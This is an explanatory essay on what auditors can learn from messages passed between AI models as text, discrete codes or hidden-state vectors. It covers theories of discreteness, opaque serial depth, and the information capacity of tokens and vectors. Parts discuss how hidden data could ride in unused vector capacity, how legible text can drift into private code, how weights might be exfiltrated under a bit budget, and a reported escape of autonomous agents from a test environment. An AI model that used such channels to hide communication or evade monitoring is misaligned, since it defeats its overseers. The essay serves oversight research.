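# What discrete token channels between AI models give an auditor

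## Models that send each other messages, and what an auditor wants from them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI models, or several copies of one model in different roles, that work on a task by sending each other messages. In a common arrangement, a planner proposes a strategy, a critic comments on it, and other models carry it out. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a larger system, a demonstration in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system.

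In deployed systems, models send each other ordinary text because, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), it is the only representation all the models share. The text also serves as an audit log, as Liu (2026) notes in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen methods for doing without text. An auditor (a person or system that examines what models sent each other, during or after the exchange) can open the log and read it. Researchers have also trained models to write in symbols with no prior meaning, and built systems whose models exchange raw vectors, which are lists of numbers taken from inside the network. An auditor cannot read either of these the way they would read English.

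### How a model writes and reads tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Software stores each token as a whole number. Qwen3, a family of open models that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one vector per row and one row per token. In Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, each row holds 4,096 numbers, and token number 5,000 always corresponds to row 5,000. The vectors then pass through the model's 36 layers (*Positions Are Not Facts*, 2026). Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, drawing on the positions before it. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

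To produce the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the latest position, h, and compares it with an output matrix U that also has one row per token. The dot product of h with a token's row is that token's score, z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then appends the token to the sequence and starts again. Suppose a planner has written "Search the" and the probabilities are 0.6 for "kitchen", 0.3 for "hall" and 0.1 for everything else. If the draw gives "kitchen", the number for "kitchen" goes into the message, but that number doesn't show that "hall" had a probability of 0.3.

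The receiving model looks up each token in its own embedding table and computes its own hidden states from those embeddings. If the two models have different vocabularies, the message is sent as text and the receiver's tokenizer splits it into tokens again. The sender's hidden states influence the receiver only through the tokens in the message.

Some systems also send the KV cache, which stores numbers the model uses for attention. Inside each layer, the model computes two further sets of numbers for every position, a key and a value. When it processes a later position, it computes a query, compares the query with all the earlier keys, and takes in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. This is attention. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the software keeps them in memory as the KV cache. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, with eight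 key-value pairs per token in each layer and 128 numbers in each key and each value, so its cache holds 73,728 numbers per token. *Agent Primitives* (2026) notes that what the model generates depends on the token sequence only through these accumulated keys and values. Someone who can write into the cache can therefore steer the model without sending it any tokens.

### Sending the internal state instead

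Passing such internal vectors from one model to another is usually called latent communication. The simpler variety sends hidden states. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the last-layer hidden states that a planning model computes while it writes a plan, and inserts them into a second model's input where embedding rows would normally go. Two special tokens mark where the message begins and ends. A small trained adapter rescales the vectors, and the receiving model must also be trained to use them.

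The other variety sends the KV cache. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, LatentMAS, which needs no extra training. In one configuration it runs a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver in a chain. The planner takes in the question and its role instructions and computes a last-layer hidden state h. Instead of sampling a token, the software multiplies h by a matrix A and feeds the result back in as the next input. The multiplication is needed because last-layer hidden states differ statistically from embedding rows. A ≈ U⁺E, where E is the embedding table and U⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, so A maps every token's output row as close as possible to the same token's embedding row. After a set number of these steps (40 to 80 worked best), the software copies the planner's KV cache from every layer and places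 it in front of the critic's own. The critic then continues as though it had done the planner's computation itself. Only the solver, at the end of the chain, produces text.

Developers want models to pass caches instead of text mainly for speed. A sender must generate text one token at a time, which is slow. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed a handoff between two small models, which took 1,596 milliseconds by text and 445 by cache. The sender spent 1,312 milliseconds of the text handoff writing an 80-token message. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, Zou and colleagues' chain of Qwen3-8B models took 2,808 seconds per run with text and 688 with caches.

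The second motive is to lose less information. A hidden state reflects the alternatives to the chosen token and how likely each was. Liu points out that sampling discards this information, since one token carries at most about 17 bits. The gains in accuracy are much less striking than the gains in speed. On the same contest problems, LatentMAS scored 56.7 percent against 53.3 for text, a difference of one problem on a thirty-problem exam. Its average advantage over text was 2.8 percent in the chain and 4.6 percent in a second arrangement, where several specialists report to a summarizer. On some tests it matched text or did slightly worse. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) also objects to this line of work on the grounds that a better score does not establish that the receiver used what was in the vectors.

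One limitation Du and colleagues list for their method is that people cannot read the messages directly, which makes debugging, monitoring and analyzing failures harder.

### A planner, an executor and 64 positions

The alternatives are easier to compare with an example. A planner sends an executor one message of 64 positions, and both models are copies of Qwen3-8B.

Over a text channel, the message is 64 tokens of English, perhaps fifty words, saying to look for the mug in the kitchen first, then try the hall, and so on. The log stores the message as 64 whole numbers, each the ID of one of 151,669 tokens, which can be decoded into the exact text.

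The planner writes 64 symbols over a code channel, drawn from a set of 64 that have no meaning fixed in advance. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) added 64 such tokens to Qwen3-8B, gave them random rows in the embedding table, and trained the model to write a short string of them, at most 128, where it would otherwise have reasoned in words. While the model writes codes, the software blocks every ordinary token. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained model scored 90.8 percent with an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. A version trained to reason in words scored 92.6 percent with an average of 1,671. That paper's model writes the codes for its own later use, whereas the planner in our example writes them for the executor, whose embedding table has rows for the same 64 codes. The log holds 64 numbers between 0 and 63.

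Over a vector channel, the message is 64 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, or 262,144 numbers in all. If the planner hands over its KV cache for those positions, it sends about 4.7 million numbers. (LatentMAS also passes on the cache for the planner's prompt, so its real messages are larger.) Sixty-four is a realistic length here too, since Du and colleagues trained a planner to compress its messages to 64 hidden states. This cut the time to produce a message from 9.19 seconds to 1.16, while the receiver's success rate on simulated household tasks fell from 70.5 to 67.1 percent.

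### Four questions

An auditor first needs to know exactly what was sent in any of these messages. That takes a complete and exact record, which may not exist for vectors. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists hidden states and KV caches among the evidence that exists only briefly and that operators rarely keep. An investigator who arrives a week after an incident finds that the memory that held them has long since been reused.

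An auditor also wants to know whether a message was produced as claimed. The log attributes it to a particular version of a planner, working from a particular prompt. That can be false because someone altered the message in transit. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to protect the integrity of caches in transit, a problem it says earlier work on cache handoffs neglected. The attribution can also be false because another model, or the same model after an unannounced update, wrote the message. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the lack of a reliable way to attest a model's version as an open problem. Liu points out that a sender with valid credentials can still transmit harmful content, so a genuine message isn't necessarily harmless.

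Then the auditor asks whether the message is unusual. This requires a set of ordinary messages and a way to compare them with the new one, such as by length or how often each symbol occurs. A planner given a new kind of task will also write unusual messages, so an unusual message is a reason to look further but proves little by itself.

The last question is what the message means, both what it conveys about the task and what the executor does differently because of it. An auditor can get a first answer by reading a message in English, though that answer will be wrong if the two models use the words for something else. A message in codes can't be read this way. Ramji and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem about a car that drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in total. The model's reasoning appears as C, AE, F, A, BB,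 D, G, BA, H, AC, B, AD, F, followed by the correct answer, 120 km. An auditor can copy that string without error, confirm which model wrote it and count its symbols, but none of this shows which symbol, if any, stands for the half-hour rest.

### Three levels of access

How well an auditor can answer these questions depends on what the auditor is allowed to access. The usual terms, black-box, grey-box and white-box access, don't help much because writers define "grey-box" differently. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but cannot see inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes some hidden states in grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box". For messages between models, it is simpler to list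 what the auditor has.

At the lowest level this is the log alone. The auditor can read it, count symbols and compare messages with one another.

At the next level, the auditor has the log and can run a copy of the receiver, here the executor. This allows replay, which means running the executor again on its logged inputs. The auditor can leave the inputs unchanged to see whether the executor acts as it did before, or alter one message to see whether its actions change. The copy has to accept what the channel carries. An executor behind an ordinary text interface cannot take in a vector, and it can take in code 17 only if its embedding table has the row that code 17 refers to. Having a copy of the executor also does not show that the planner wrote the message.

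At the highest level, the auditor has the log and the weights, the learned numbers that make up the two models. The auditor can then inspect the embedding row for code 17 and the hidden states it produces in the executor, and can rerun the planner from its logged prompt to check whether it produces the same message.

Outside investigators often have much less than the top level of access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. How much additional access helps depends on the task. When Goyal and colleagues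 trained small networks to act as auditors, access to one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by language models, but access to more layers was not. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than access did. None of their tasks involved messages between models, so here the results are only a reason not to assume that one level of access suits all four questions.

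Ramji and colleagues suggest that their codes, because they are discrete, expose a structured segment that others can analyze, and they mention auditing as a use. With four questions and three levels of access, that suggestion divides into twelve narrower ones, some of which may hold while others fail. English and the 64 codes are both discrete, but only English starts with a meaning. The vectors also start without one but aren't discrete, so comparing them with the codes tests the effect of discreteness itself. At each level of access, which of the four questions can an auditor answer better from 64 arbitrary code numbers than from 64 vectors, and is the question of meaning among them?

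## When a channel counts as discrete

Comparing the 64 codes with the 64 vectors tests the effect of discreteness only if the codes are discrete and the vectors are not. That difference isn't obvious, because a computer stores both as strings of zeros and ones. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Haugeland each gave an account of what separates discrete symbols from continuous ones, and most of what people expect from a discrete channel follows from those two accounts.

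### Telling which symbol it is

Goodman's account is part of a theory of symbols in art, which had to explain, for example, how a score determines which performances count as performances of the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that Goodman distinguished marks from characters. A mark is a particular bit of ink or sound, and a character is the symbol it belongs to. A capital A and a small a are two marks of one character. Goodman required that no mark belong to more than one character (disjointness), and that it always be possible in principle to determine which character a mark belongs to (finite differentiation). The alphabet meets both requirements. A thermometer without gradations doesn't if every height of the mercury counts as a different temperature, because there is always another height between any two. Goodman called such schemes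 dense.

In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) started from games. In peg solitaire, a peg is either in a slot or not, with no borderline cases. A player can check whether a move is legal by looking at a finite number of things, and nothing outside the game matters, including the color and weight of the pegs. Haugeland called a system with these properties digital. The game would be the same with marbles instead of pegs, or with helicopters on a large enough board. Similarly, every pawn in a fancy chess set may be a different figurine, but they are all pawns because the rules treat them alike.

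Perfect copying follows from this. Suppose a circuit represents 0 by zero volts and 1 by one volt, and each copy introduces a small error. A circuit that receives 0.9 volts treats it as a 1 and outputs a fresh 1.0, which removes the error. If every voltage counted as a different symbol, the circuit would have no basis for correcting 0.9, and the next copy would add its own error. Lavagnino, in *Digital and Analog Texts*, takes exact copying to be Haugeland's main point about digital devices, and notes that real computer circuits constantly push voltages toward the high or low extreme to keep copies exact. Whether two symbols are the same also has a definite yes or no answer, so an auditor can copy the planner's 64 code numbers a thousand times, compare the last copy with the first, and know whether they match.

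The exactness covers only what the system treats as part of the symbol. Lavagnino quotes the computer scientist Peter Gutmann on hard disks, where a 1 written over an old 0 comes out at about 0.95, and a 1 written over an old 1 at about 1.05. The disk reads both as 1, but someone with the right equipment can measure the difference and recover the earlier data. A log of code numbers likewise leaves out anything the logging software doesn't treat as part of a code, such as how long the planner took to write it.

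Neither account requires the symbols to mean anything. Goodman had separate requirements for how characters relate to what they stand for, and English doesn't meet them, since "cape" can mean a garment or a piece of land. For Haugeland, any meaning the tokens have is "utterly irrelevant" to a formal system as such. The 64 codes in the example meet both accounts' requirements whether or not anyone, including the executor, can make sense of them.

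### Stored vectors pass the same tests

If the software stores each of a hidden state's 4,096 numbers in 16 bits, the whole vector takes 65,536 bits and is one of at most 2^65,536 patterns. Each stored vector has exactly one pattern, and an auditor can tell whether two vectors are the same by comparing their bits, which takes a computer almost no time. Stored vectors can also be copied exactly. The vector channel therefore meets Goodman's two requirements, and its characters come from a very large alphabet.

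The philosopher David Lewis thought that finiteness of this kind was not enough to make a representation digital. In *Analog and Digital*, a 1971 reply to Goodman, he described a computer that represents numbers by electrical resistance. One version sets the resistance by sliding a contact along a wire, and another uses a switch with a very large but finite number of positions to add one-ohm resistors to the circuit. The switch version meets Goodman's differentiation requirement and isn't dense, but Lewis counted it as analog because it still represents a number by an amount of resistance.

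Hidden states are more like Lewis's switch than like pegs. Changing the last bit of one of a vector's 4,096 numbers moves the vector very slightly, and the executor, which multiplies and adds these numbers, will usually compute nearly the same thing. Changing code 17 to code 18 replaces one row of the embedding table with another that may not resemble it at all. Exact equality is therefore a poor test of whether two vectors do the same job, because vectors that differ as symbols can be practically interchangeable for the executor. This is the reverse of the chess set, where visibly different figurines are the same symbol.

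So whether a vector is discrete depends on what reads it. Haigh argues in *Defining Digitalities I* that being digital is a feature of the way a person or machine reads an object as symbols from a finite set, not of the object itself. Lavagnino makes a similar point with Goodman's example of a clock dial, which allows readings of any precision, although people usually read it to the minute. The software that logs a vector reads it digitally, bit by bit, while the executor responds to the size of the numbers. An auditor who finds the bit patterns too fine can round the numbers, as people do when they read a clock.

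### Rounding a vector to a codebook

The standard way to round a whole vector is vector quantization. Someone fixes a codebook of K vectors, c₁ to c_K, each as long as the vectors to be rounded. For a hidden state h, the software finds the nearest entry and records its index:

k(h) = argminⱼ ‖h − cⱼ‖²

Here ‖h − cⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in h and those in cⱼ, and argmin picks the index j that makes this sum smallest. If two entries are equally near, a fixed rule, such as taking the lower index, breaks the tie. Suppose each vector has two numbers and the codebook entries are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The squared distances from the vector (0.8, 0.3) to these entries are 0.73, 0.13, 1.13 and 0.53, so its index is 2. The planner sends "2" and the executor looks up (1, 0), so the executor never receives the difference between (0.8, 0.3) and (1, 0).

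Rounding each vector to an entry in a codebook turns a vector channel into a code channel, but it loses precision that is hard to recover. If hidden states varied freely in all 4,096 directions, halving the typical rounding error would take roughly 2^4,096 times as many entries. Codebooks of practical size can work only where the vectors cluster, or where training has adapted the sender and receiver to the codebook.

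It also matters whether the channel does the rounding or the auditor does it afterwards. If the channel does it, the index is everything the executor received. If the planner sends the full vector and an auditor rounds a logged copy, the executor has also received the part that the auditor threw away, and may have acted on it. The auditor's symbols may also differ from the receiver's. Hayashi (2026), in *Lost and Found in Translation*, studied autoencoders, in which an encoder network turns data into a vector and a decoder network turns the vector back into data. He derived one rule for dividing the vectors into cells from the encoder and another from the decoder, then measured how often both gave the same vector the same label. In one training run, agreement was 0.245 at an early checkpoint and 0.980 at the last. In a network that does the rounding itself, it was 1.000. Either rule gives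 a definite answer to whether two vectors are the same symbol, but before the rules converge, their answers can differ.

### Codebooks of four sizes

With a large enough codebook, rounding does nothing. If the codebook contains all 2^65,536 patterns, the nearest entry to any stored vector is the vector itself. Codes and vectors therefore lie on one scale, and an auditor can ask at what point on it the advantages of a discrete channel disappear. The table takes the planner's 64-position message and assumes that the planner uses all entries equally often and independently. An average count of 100 per symbol serves as a rough benchmark for a useful frequency table. (How many symbols a particular statistical test needs is a separate matter.)

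| Codebook entries | Can the auditor test equality? | Will symbols recur within one message? | Can the auditor list the vocabulary? | Messages for an average count of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | Certainly; at least 56 positions repeat an earlier symbol | Yes, in a few lines | 13 |
| 64 | Yes | Almost certainly; about 23 positions do | Yes, on a page | 100 |
| 150,000 | Yes | Probably not; the chance of any repeat is about 1.3 percent | Yes, as a large file | About 234,000 |
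| 2^65,536 | Yes | No | No | No achievable number |

An auditor can test equality in every row, so equality testing can't be what separates codes from vectors. The other properties fail at different codebook sizes. Recurrence within a message mostly disappears by 150,000 entries. Counting depends on how much the auditor has logged. A busy system might produce 234,000 messages in a short time, but an auditor investigating a single incident won't have that many. Listing remains feasible at larger sizes than counting. A codebook of a trillion entries would take about eight petabytes, which a data center can store, but reaching an average count of 100 would take more than 1.5 trillion messages. At 2^65,536 entries, a frequency table would just repeat the log with a 1 beside nearly every entry.

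Real symbols don't occur equally often, which affects two of the rows. English has a vocabulary of about the third size, but "the" and the comma will probably appear several times in 64 tokens, so an auditor can learn something about common words from a small log. Learning about rare words takes far longer than the table suggests. An exact vector can also recur if someone copies it or if the same model processes the same input in the same way again. An auditor can therefore catch a resent message by checking for equal vectors, but can't learn from this how the planner normally uses its vectors.

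The table's results hold when a symbol is what the receiver takes in at one position, either a whole vector or a single code. Counting smaller or larger units is possible, but it measures something different. Treating a whole vector as one symbol could seem to favor codes, because an auditor can also tabulate the 16-bit numbers inside the vectors. Each number has only 65,536 possible values, fewer than Qwen3 has tokens, and a message of 64 vectors contains 262,144 such numbers, or four for every value. But pooling the numbers mixes 4,096 different quantities, and keeping them apart leaves 64 observations of each per message. The executor's layers also combine all 4,096 numbers, whereas the executor looks up each code as a unit. Codes look just as bad if a whole message of 64 positions counts as one symbol, since even a codebook of eight entries then allows 2^192 symbols, and an auditor shouldn't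 expect any to recur.

A channel can therefore be more or less discrete in the sense that is useful for oversight. An auditor learns much more from the sizes of the codebook and the log than from the word "discrete".

### Where the symbols got their meaning

English does worse than the 64 codes on most of the table, but it is the only one of the three channels an auditor can read. Some researchers have therefore proposed a different standard, which depends on how a model came to use its symbols and very little on how many there are.

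The proposal comes from work on chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it reasons toward an answer. A transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) can perform only a limited number of sequential steps to produce one token. If it needs more, it has to write something down and read it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this limit to define a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an interpretable step.

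To calculate it, they describe the system as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth is the longest path through the circuit, so operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because pairs can be added in parallel. Their example is a small network with one input and two hidden layers of four units. The first layer takes two steps (a multiplication and a nonlinear function), the second takes four because it must also add four numbers, and the output takes three, for a total of nine. They then mark some points in the circuit as interpretable and take the greatest depth between one such point and the next. Since finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, they calculate upper bounds. With tokens as the interpretable points, these range from 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model,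 to 11,662 for the 27B version.

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clean definition. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is at that point, or considering whether training pushed it toward human language and toward little else. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed the idea about training into a stricter test. They count a point as interpretable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which has these conditions:

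- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. This can be code, images or audio as well as prose.
- Nobody has since expanded the set of possible outputs. Virtually every token must have its meaning from pre-training or, like an end-of-text marker, an individually assigned meaning that people understand.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another type of data, such as an encoding of hidden states.
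- Training has not passed gradients back through the tokens. (Gradients are the signals that tell training how to adjust each number. Choosing a token normally blocks them.) The authors think this already follows from the other conditions but state it for clarity.

The 64 reserved codes fail the second condition, which greatly increases the depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of one pass through a standard transformer as L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state and S the number of positions in the input. For a model of Qwen3-8B's shape with 32,768 positions, that is 36 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,880. If the planner writes to the executor in English, the depth of the whole exchange stays at 2,880 however long the message is. If it writes 64 codes and reads each one back before computing the next, the longest opaque path runs through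 64 passes of the planner and one of the executor, for a depth of 65 × 2,880 = 187,200. Feeding back 64 hidden states in the same way gives the same depth, so replacing vectors with codes has no benefit by this measure.

The third condition deals with vectors encoded as words. A natural language autoencoder consists of one model that describes a hidden state in text and another that reconstructs the hidden state from the text. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a system that uses such a pair to pass its hidden states from step to step. Every token in its log would be an ordinary word that an auditor could copy, list and count. But if the text is long enough for near-perfect reconstruction, the system does the same thing as one that passes vectors. Training also rewards text that makes the hidden state recoverable, whether or not it describes the state in a sense that people would recognize,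 so the words may turn into an arbitrary code.

Vector quantization with the embedding table as the codebook would have the same problem. The planner's message might come out as "kitchen lamp seven", where "kitchen" means only that the row for "kitchen" was the nearest one. Sheffield and colleagues object for this reason to a related method that adds several tokens' embeddings together. They say that even if the software rounded the sum to an existing token, the token would no longer mean what it meant in pre-training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, count similar mixtures of tokens as interpretable because they are still based on tokens and the training is unchanged. This disagreement suggests that knowing a system's training history doesn't settle every case.

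An auditor may not know how a channel was trained. The English words in a log could come from an ordinary text channel or from an autoencoder, and the log may not show which. Even an auditor with both models' weights has no record of how the developers trained them. Developers can apply the standard more easily, and Sheffield and colleagues want them to calculate and report their models' depth.

Sheffield and colleagues also discuss an alternative that needs no judgment about training: counting any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time as discrete. This would separate the codebooks in the table, which have up to 150,000 entries (about 17 bits), from the full vectors. The 64 codes would then count as no more opaque than English, which they think might be unfortunate because such codes could be hard to monitor. In favor of this approach, they suggest that vectors may start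 to offer real advantages over text at a smaller scale of training than codes do. In that case, a limit on bits would catch the method that developers are more likely to adopt.

Depth also doesn't capture a switch from English messages to vectors if the two models already reason at length in hidden states, as Sheffield and colleagues point out. In addition to depth, they propose tracking the total computation in any group of models whose exchanges don't pass through natural-language-rooted tokens. By this measure, a thousand similar agents that write to each other in English are a thousand separate systems, but they count as one system with a thousand times the computation if they exchange codes or vectors instead.

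The standard's main weakness is that text can become illegible and still qualify. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards the planner and executor only for finishing tasks quickly, and over time their English shrinks to fragments that nobody else can follow. The tokens remain natural-language-rooted, and the depth remains 2,880. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that people can apply before training begins, when nobody knows how the text will turn out. They considered requiring the text to stay legible but lean against it, because developers would then have a reason to train the text to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

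An auditor can look for this sort of drift in a finished model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test that replaces the text with a paraphrase and checks whether the model still performs as well. If it does worse, it may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. Unfamiliar phrasing can also hurt performance, so the test usually starts with some light retraining. The test can't be used on the 64 codes, because nobody can paraphrase a string of them without already knowing what it means.

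## How many bits tokens and vectors can carry

An auditor who can't read or paraphrase a string of codes can still calculate the most information it could have conveyed. For tokens, the auditor needs only the length of the message and the size of the vocabulary.

### Counting the possible messages

A message of K tokens from a vocabulary of V can take V^K forms, so the channel's capacity, the largest number of bits it can carry per message, is at most log₂(V^K) = K log₂ V. If we round Qwen3's vocabulary to 150,000, each token carries at most 17.2 bits, and the planner's 64 tokens of English carry at most about 1,100. The 64 codes, each drawn from a set of 64, carry at most 64 × 6 = 384 bits.

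The planner's hidden states contain many more bits than that, but the excess can't get through. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, a method for passing 64 hidden states from one model to another, express this as a chain of inequalities:

I(S; E[y]) ≤ I(S; y) ≤ H(y) ≤ K log₂ V

Here S is the sender's hidden states, y is the tokens it writes, and E[y] is the embedding rows the receiver looks up. The mutual information I(S; y) is the number of bits y carries about S. The entropy H(y) is the average number of bits needed to specify y.

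The first step is the data processing inequality. The receiver computes its rows from y alone, and no computation on y can recover information about S that y doesn't contain. For example, the executor can't determine from the word "kitchen" alone whether the planner gave that word a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. The second step holds because y can't carry more bits about S than it carries in total. The third is an equality only if all V^K messages are equally likely.

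For vectors, the equivalent count is the number of bits they take up in memory. Sixty-four hidden states of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, take up 4,194,304 bits. Qwen3-8B's KV cache holds 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers per token, which at two bytes each take up 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) compared the same calculation with the memory reported by a running server, which was 143.98 KiB per token. The cache for 64 positions takes up 9.4 megabytes, or 75.5 million bits.

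### Storage size and usable capacity

Storage size is a valid upper limit on how much information vectors carry, but the limit can be very loose. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which computes its keys and values from a shorter vector at each position. Saving the short vectors takes 31,104 bytes per token, while saving the full keys and values takes 276,480. By the data processing inequality, the larger file holds no additional information, because its contents are computed from the short vectors.

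The same reasoning applies to the planner. It has the same weights as the executor, so the only new information it can send the executor comes from its prompt and its random draws. A prompt of 10,000 tokens contains at most about 172,000 bits, and each token the planner samples adds at most about 17 bits. Hidden states computed from these can't contain more information, so about 96 percent of the vectors' 4.2-million-bit capacity is unused. This smaller limit holds only if the planner computed the vectors in the normal way. A modified planner, or someone tampering with messages in transit, could fill the unused capacity with other data, and an auditor with only the log couldn't rule that out.

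Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, give a formula for the usable capacity of m vectors:

C = m · d_eff · log₂ B

d_eff is how many of a vector's numbers the sender can vary independently, and B is how many values of each the receiver can distinguish. If the planner could use 1,000 numbers per vector with four distinguishable values each, its 64 vectors would carry 128,000 bits. The formula doesn't supply d_eff or B, which depend on both models. Researchers have therefore tried to measure capacity directly.

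### What one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a model could recover from one vector. They placed a separate vector of random numbers before each text in the model's input, where an embedding row would normally go. They then adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps, keeping the model's weights fixed, so that the model predicted each token of the text more accurately. They tested 50 book passages at each length to find the greatest length the model could predict with over 99 percent accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose embedding rows also have 4,096 numbers, that length was 1,568 tokens.

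The token count overstates how much information the vector held, because a language model can predict much of a book passage without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also calculated the information gain, which is how many fewer bits it takes to encode the text using the model's predictions when the model has the vector. The gain was about 4,866 bits. With strings of random words, which the model couldn't predict, the maximum length fell to 792 tokens, but the gain was still 4,541 bits. Fan fiction published after the model's release gave a gain of 4,769 bits, so memorized books don't explain the result.

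A gain of 4,866 bits is about 7 percent of the vector's 65,536 bits of storage and nearly 290 times what one token can carry. Liu's survey compares tokens with the raw capacity of a hidden state and puts the ratio in the thousands. Much of the vector's space goes unused, partly because very different vectors can produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues started the search from different random numbers and got widely separated vectors for the same passage.

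Capacity also grows with the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B could recover 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, somewhat fewer than the 8,192 that proportional growth would give. If the larger Llama's gain grew proportionally, 64 vectors would hold about 311,000 bits, 280 times the limit for the English message.

The 99 percent test was too lenient because it supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, while a model generating text has to continue from its own output. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 99.96 percent accuracy at 1,568 tokens with the correct earlier tokens supplied, but only 40 percent without them. The few errors clustered at the first two tokens and caused the text after them to go wrong. They then tried adding one token at a time, stopping when the model could no longer reproduce the whole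 text perfectly. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits, so the original estimate in bits was only slightly too high.

How many tokens can be recovered depends on both the vector and the model reading it. Under the same test, Qwen3-8B recovered 774 tokens from a vector of the same size. After brief retraining, it recovered 625 with only its first eight layers and 119 with only the first layer.

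An auditor can't treat any of these measurements as an upper limit, since a better search might fit more into the vector. They are also weak evidence about ordinary messages, because a planner doesn't run thousands of optimization steps each time it writes to the executor. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) took hidden states from normal use, trained a network to rebuild each one from a string of bits, and estimated the entropy of the bits. In Llama-3.2-1B, the entropy rose with the amount of preceding text and then leveled off at a value that depended on the layer. Because the reconstruction is approximate, the method could miss small differences that a sender deliberately introduced.

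A model that can recover a text from a vector also can't necessarily use it. When Tarasov and colleagues put a crammed vector in front of the original text, Llama's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent. Ordinary hidden states can be more useful. Peng and colleagues gave a receiving model the last 16 hidden states of a 185-token medical plan. The corresponding tokens were a fragment naming Plummer-Vinson syndrome, but the receiver also listed the patient's symptoms and the alternatives the plan had considered less likely. Some of this may have come from the receiver's own medical knowledge, since the symptoms are typical of the syndrome.

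### Why English carries less than its limit

Tokens reach the limit of 17.2 bits each only if all of them are equally likely, which is far from true of English. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) describes arithmetic coding, a compression method that uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which a model gave probability p. With the earlier example's probabilities of 0.6 for "kitchen" and 0.3 for "hall", the two words take 0.74 and 1.74 bits.

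Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used this method on real chatbot conversations. The compressed text took 18 percent of K log₂ V when an ordinary language model supplied the probabilities, and 9 percent after they adapted the model to the topic. If the planner's English were equally predictable, its 64 tokens would carry between 100 and 200 bits, less than the 384-bit limit for the codes. Terse instructions would probably compress less well, since Rinberg and colleagues found that concise rewrites contained more bits per character.

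A planner could send more than the average by choosing unusual words, but an auditor can set a cap by limiting each message's compressed size. Suppose a gateway between the models compresses every message with a fixed model and blocks any that takes more than 200 bits. The compression gives each message its own string of bits, so at most 2^200 messages can pass, and the planner can't convey more than 200 bits by choosing among them. Ordinary English would usually pass, while a random string of 64 tokens would take about 1,100 bits or more and be blocked.

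### A daily budget

Suppose the executor runs on another company's servers, and the gateway lets the planner send 10,000 messages a day. Those messages can carry at most 10,000 × K log₂ V / 8 bytes a day. For comparison, Qwen3-8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

| Message | Most per message | Most per day | Shortest time to send 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 codes from a set of 64 | 384 bits | 480 kilobytes | 91 years |
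| 64 English tokens | 1,100 bits | 1.4 megabytes | 32 years |
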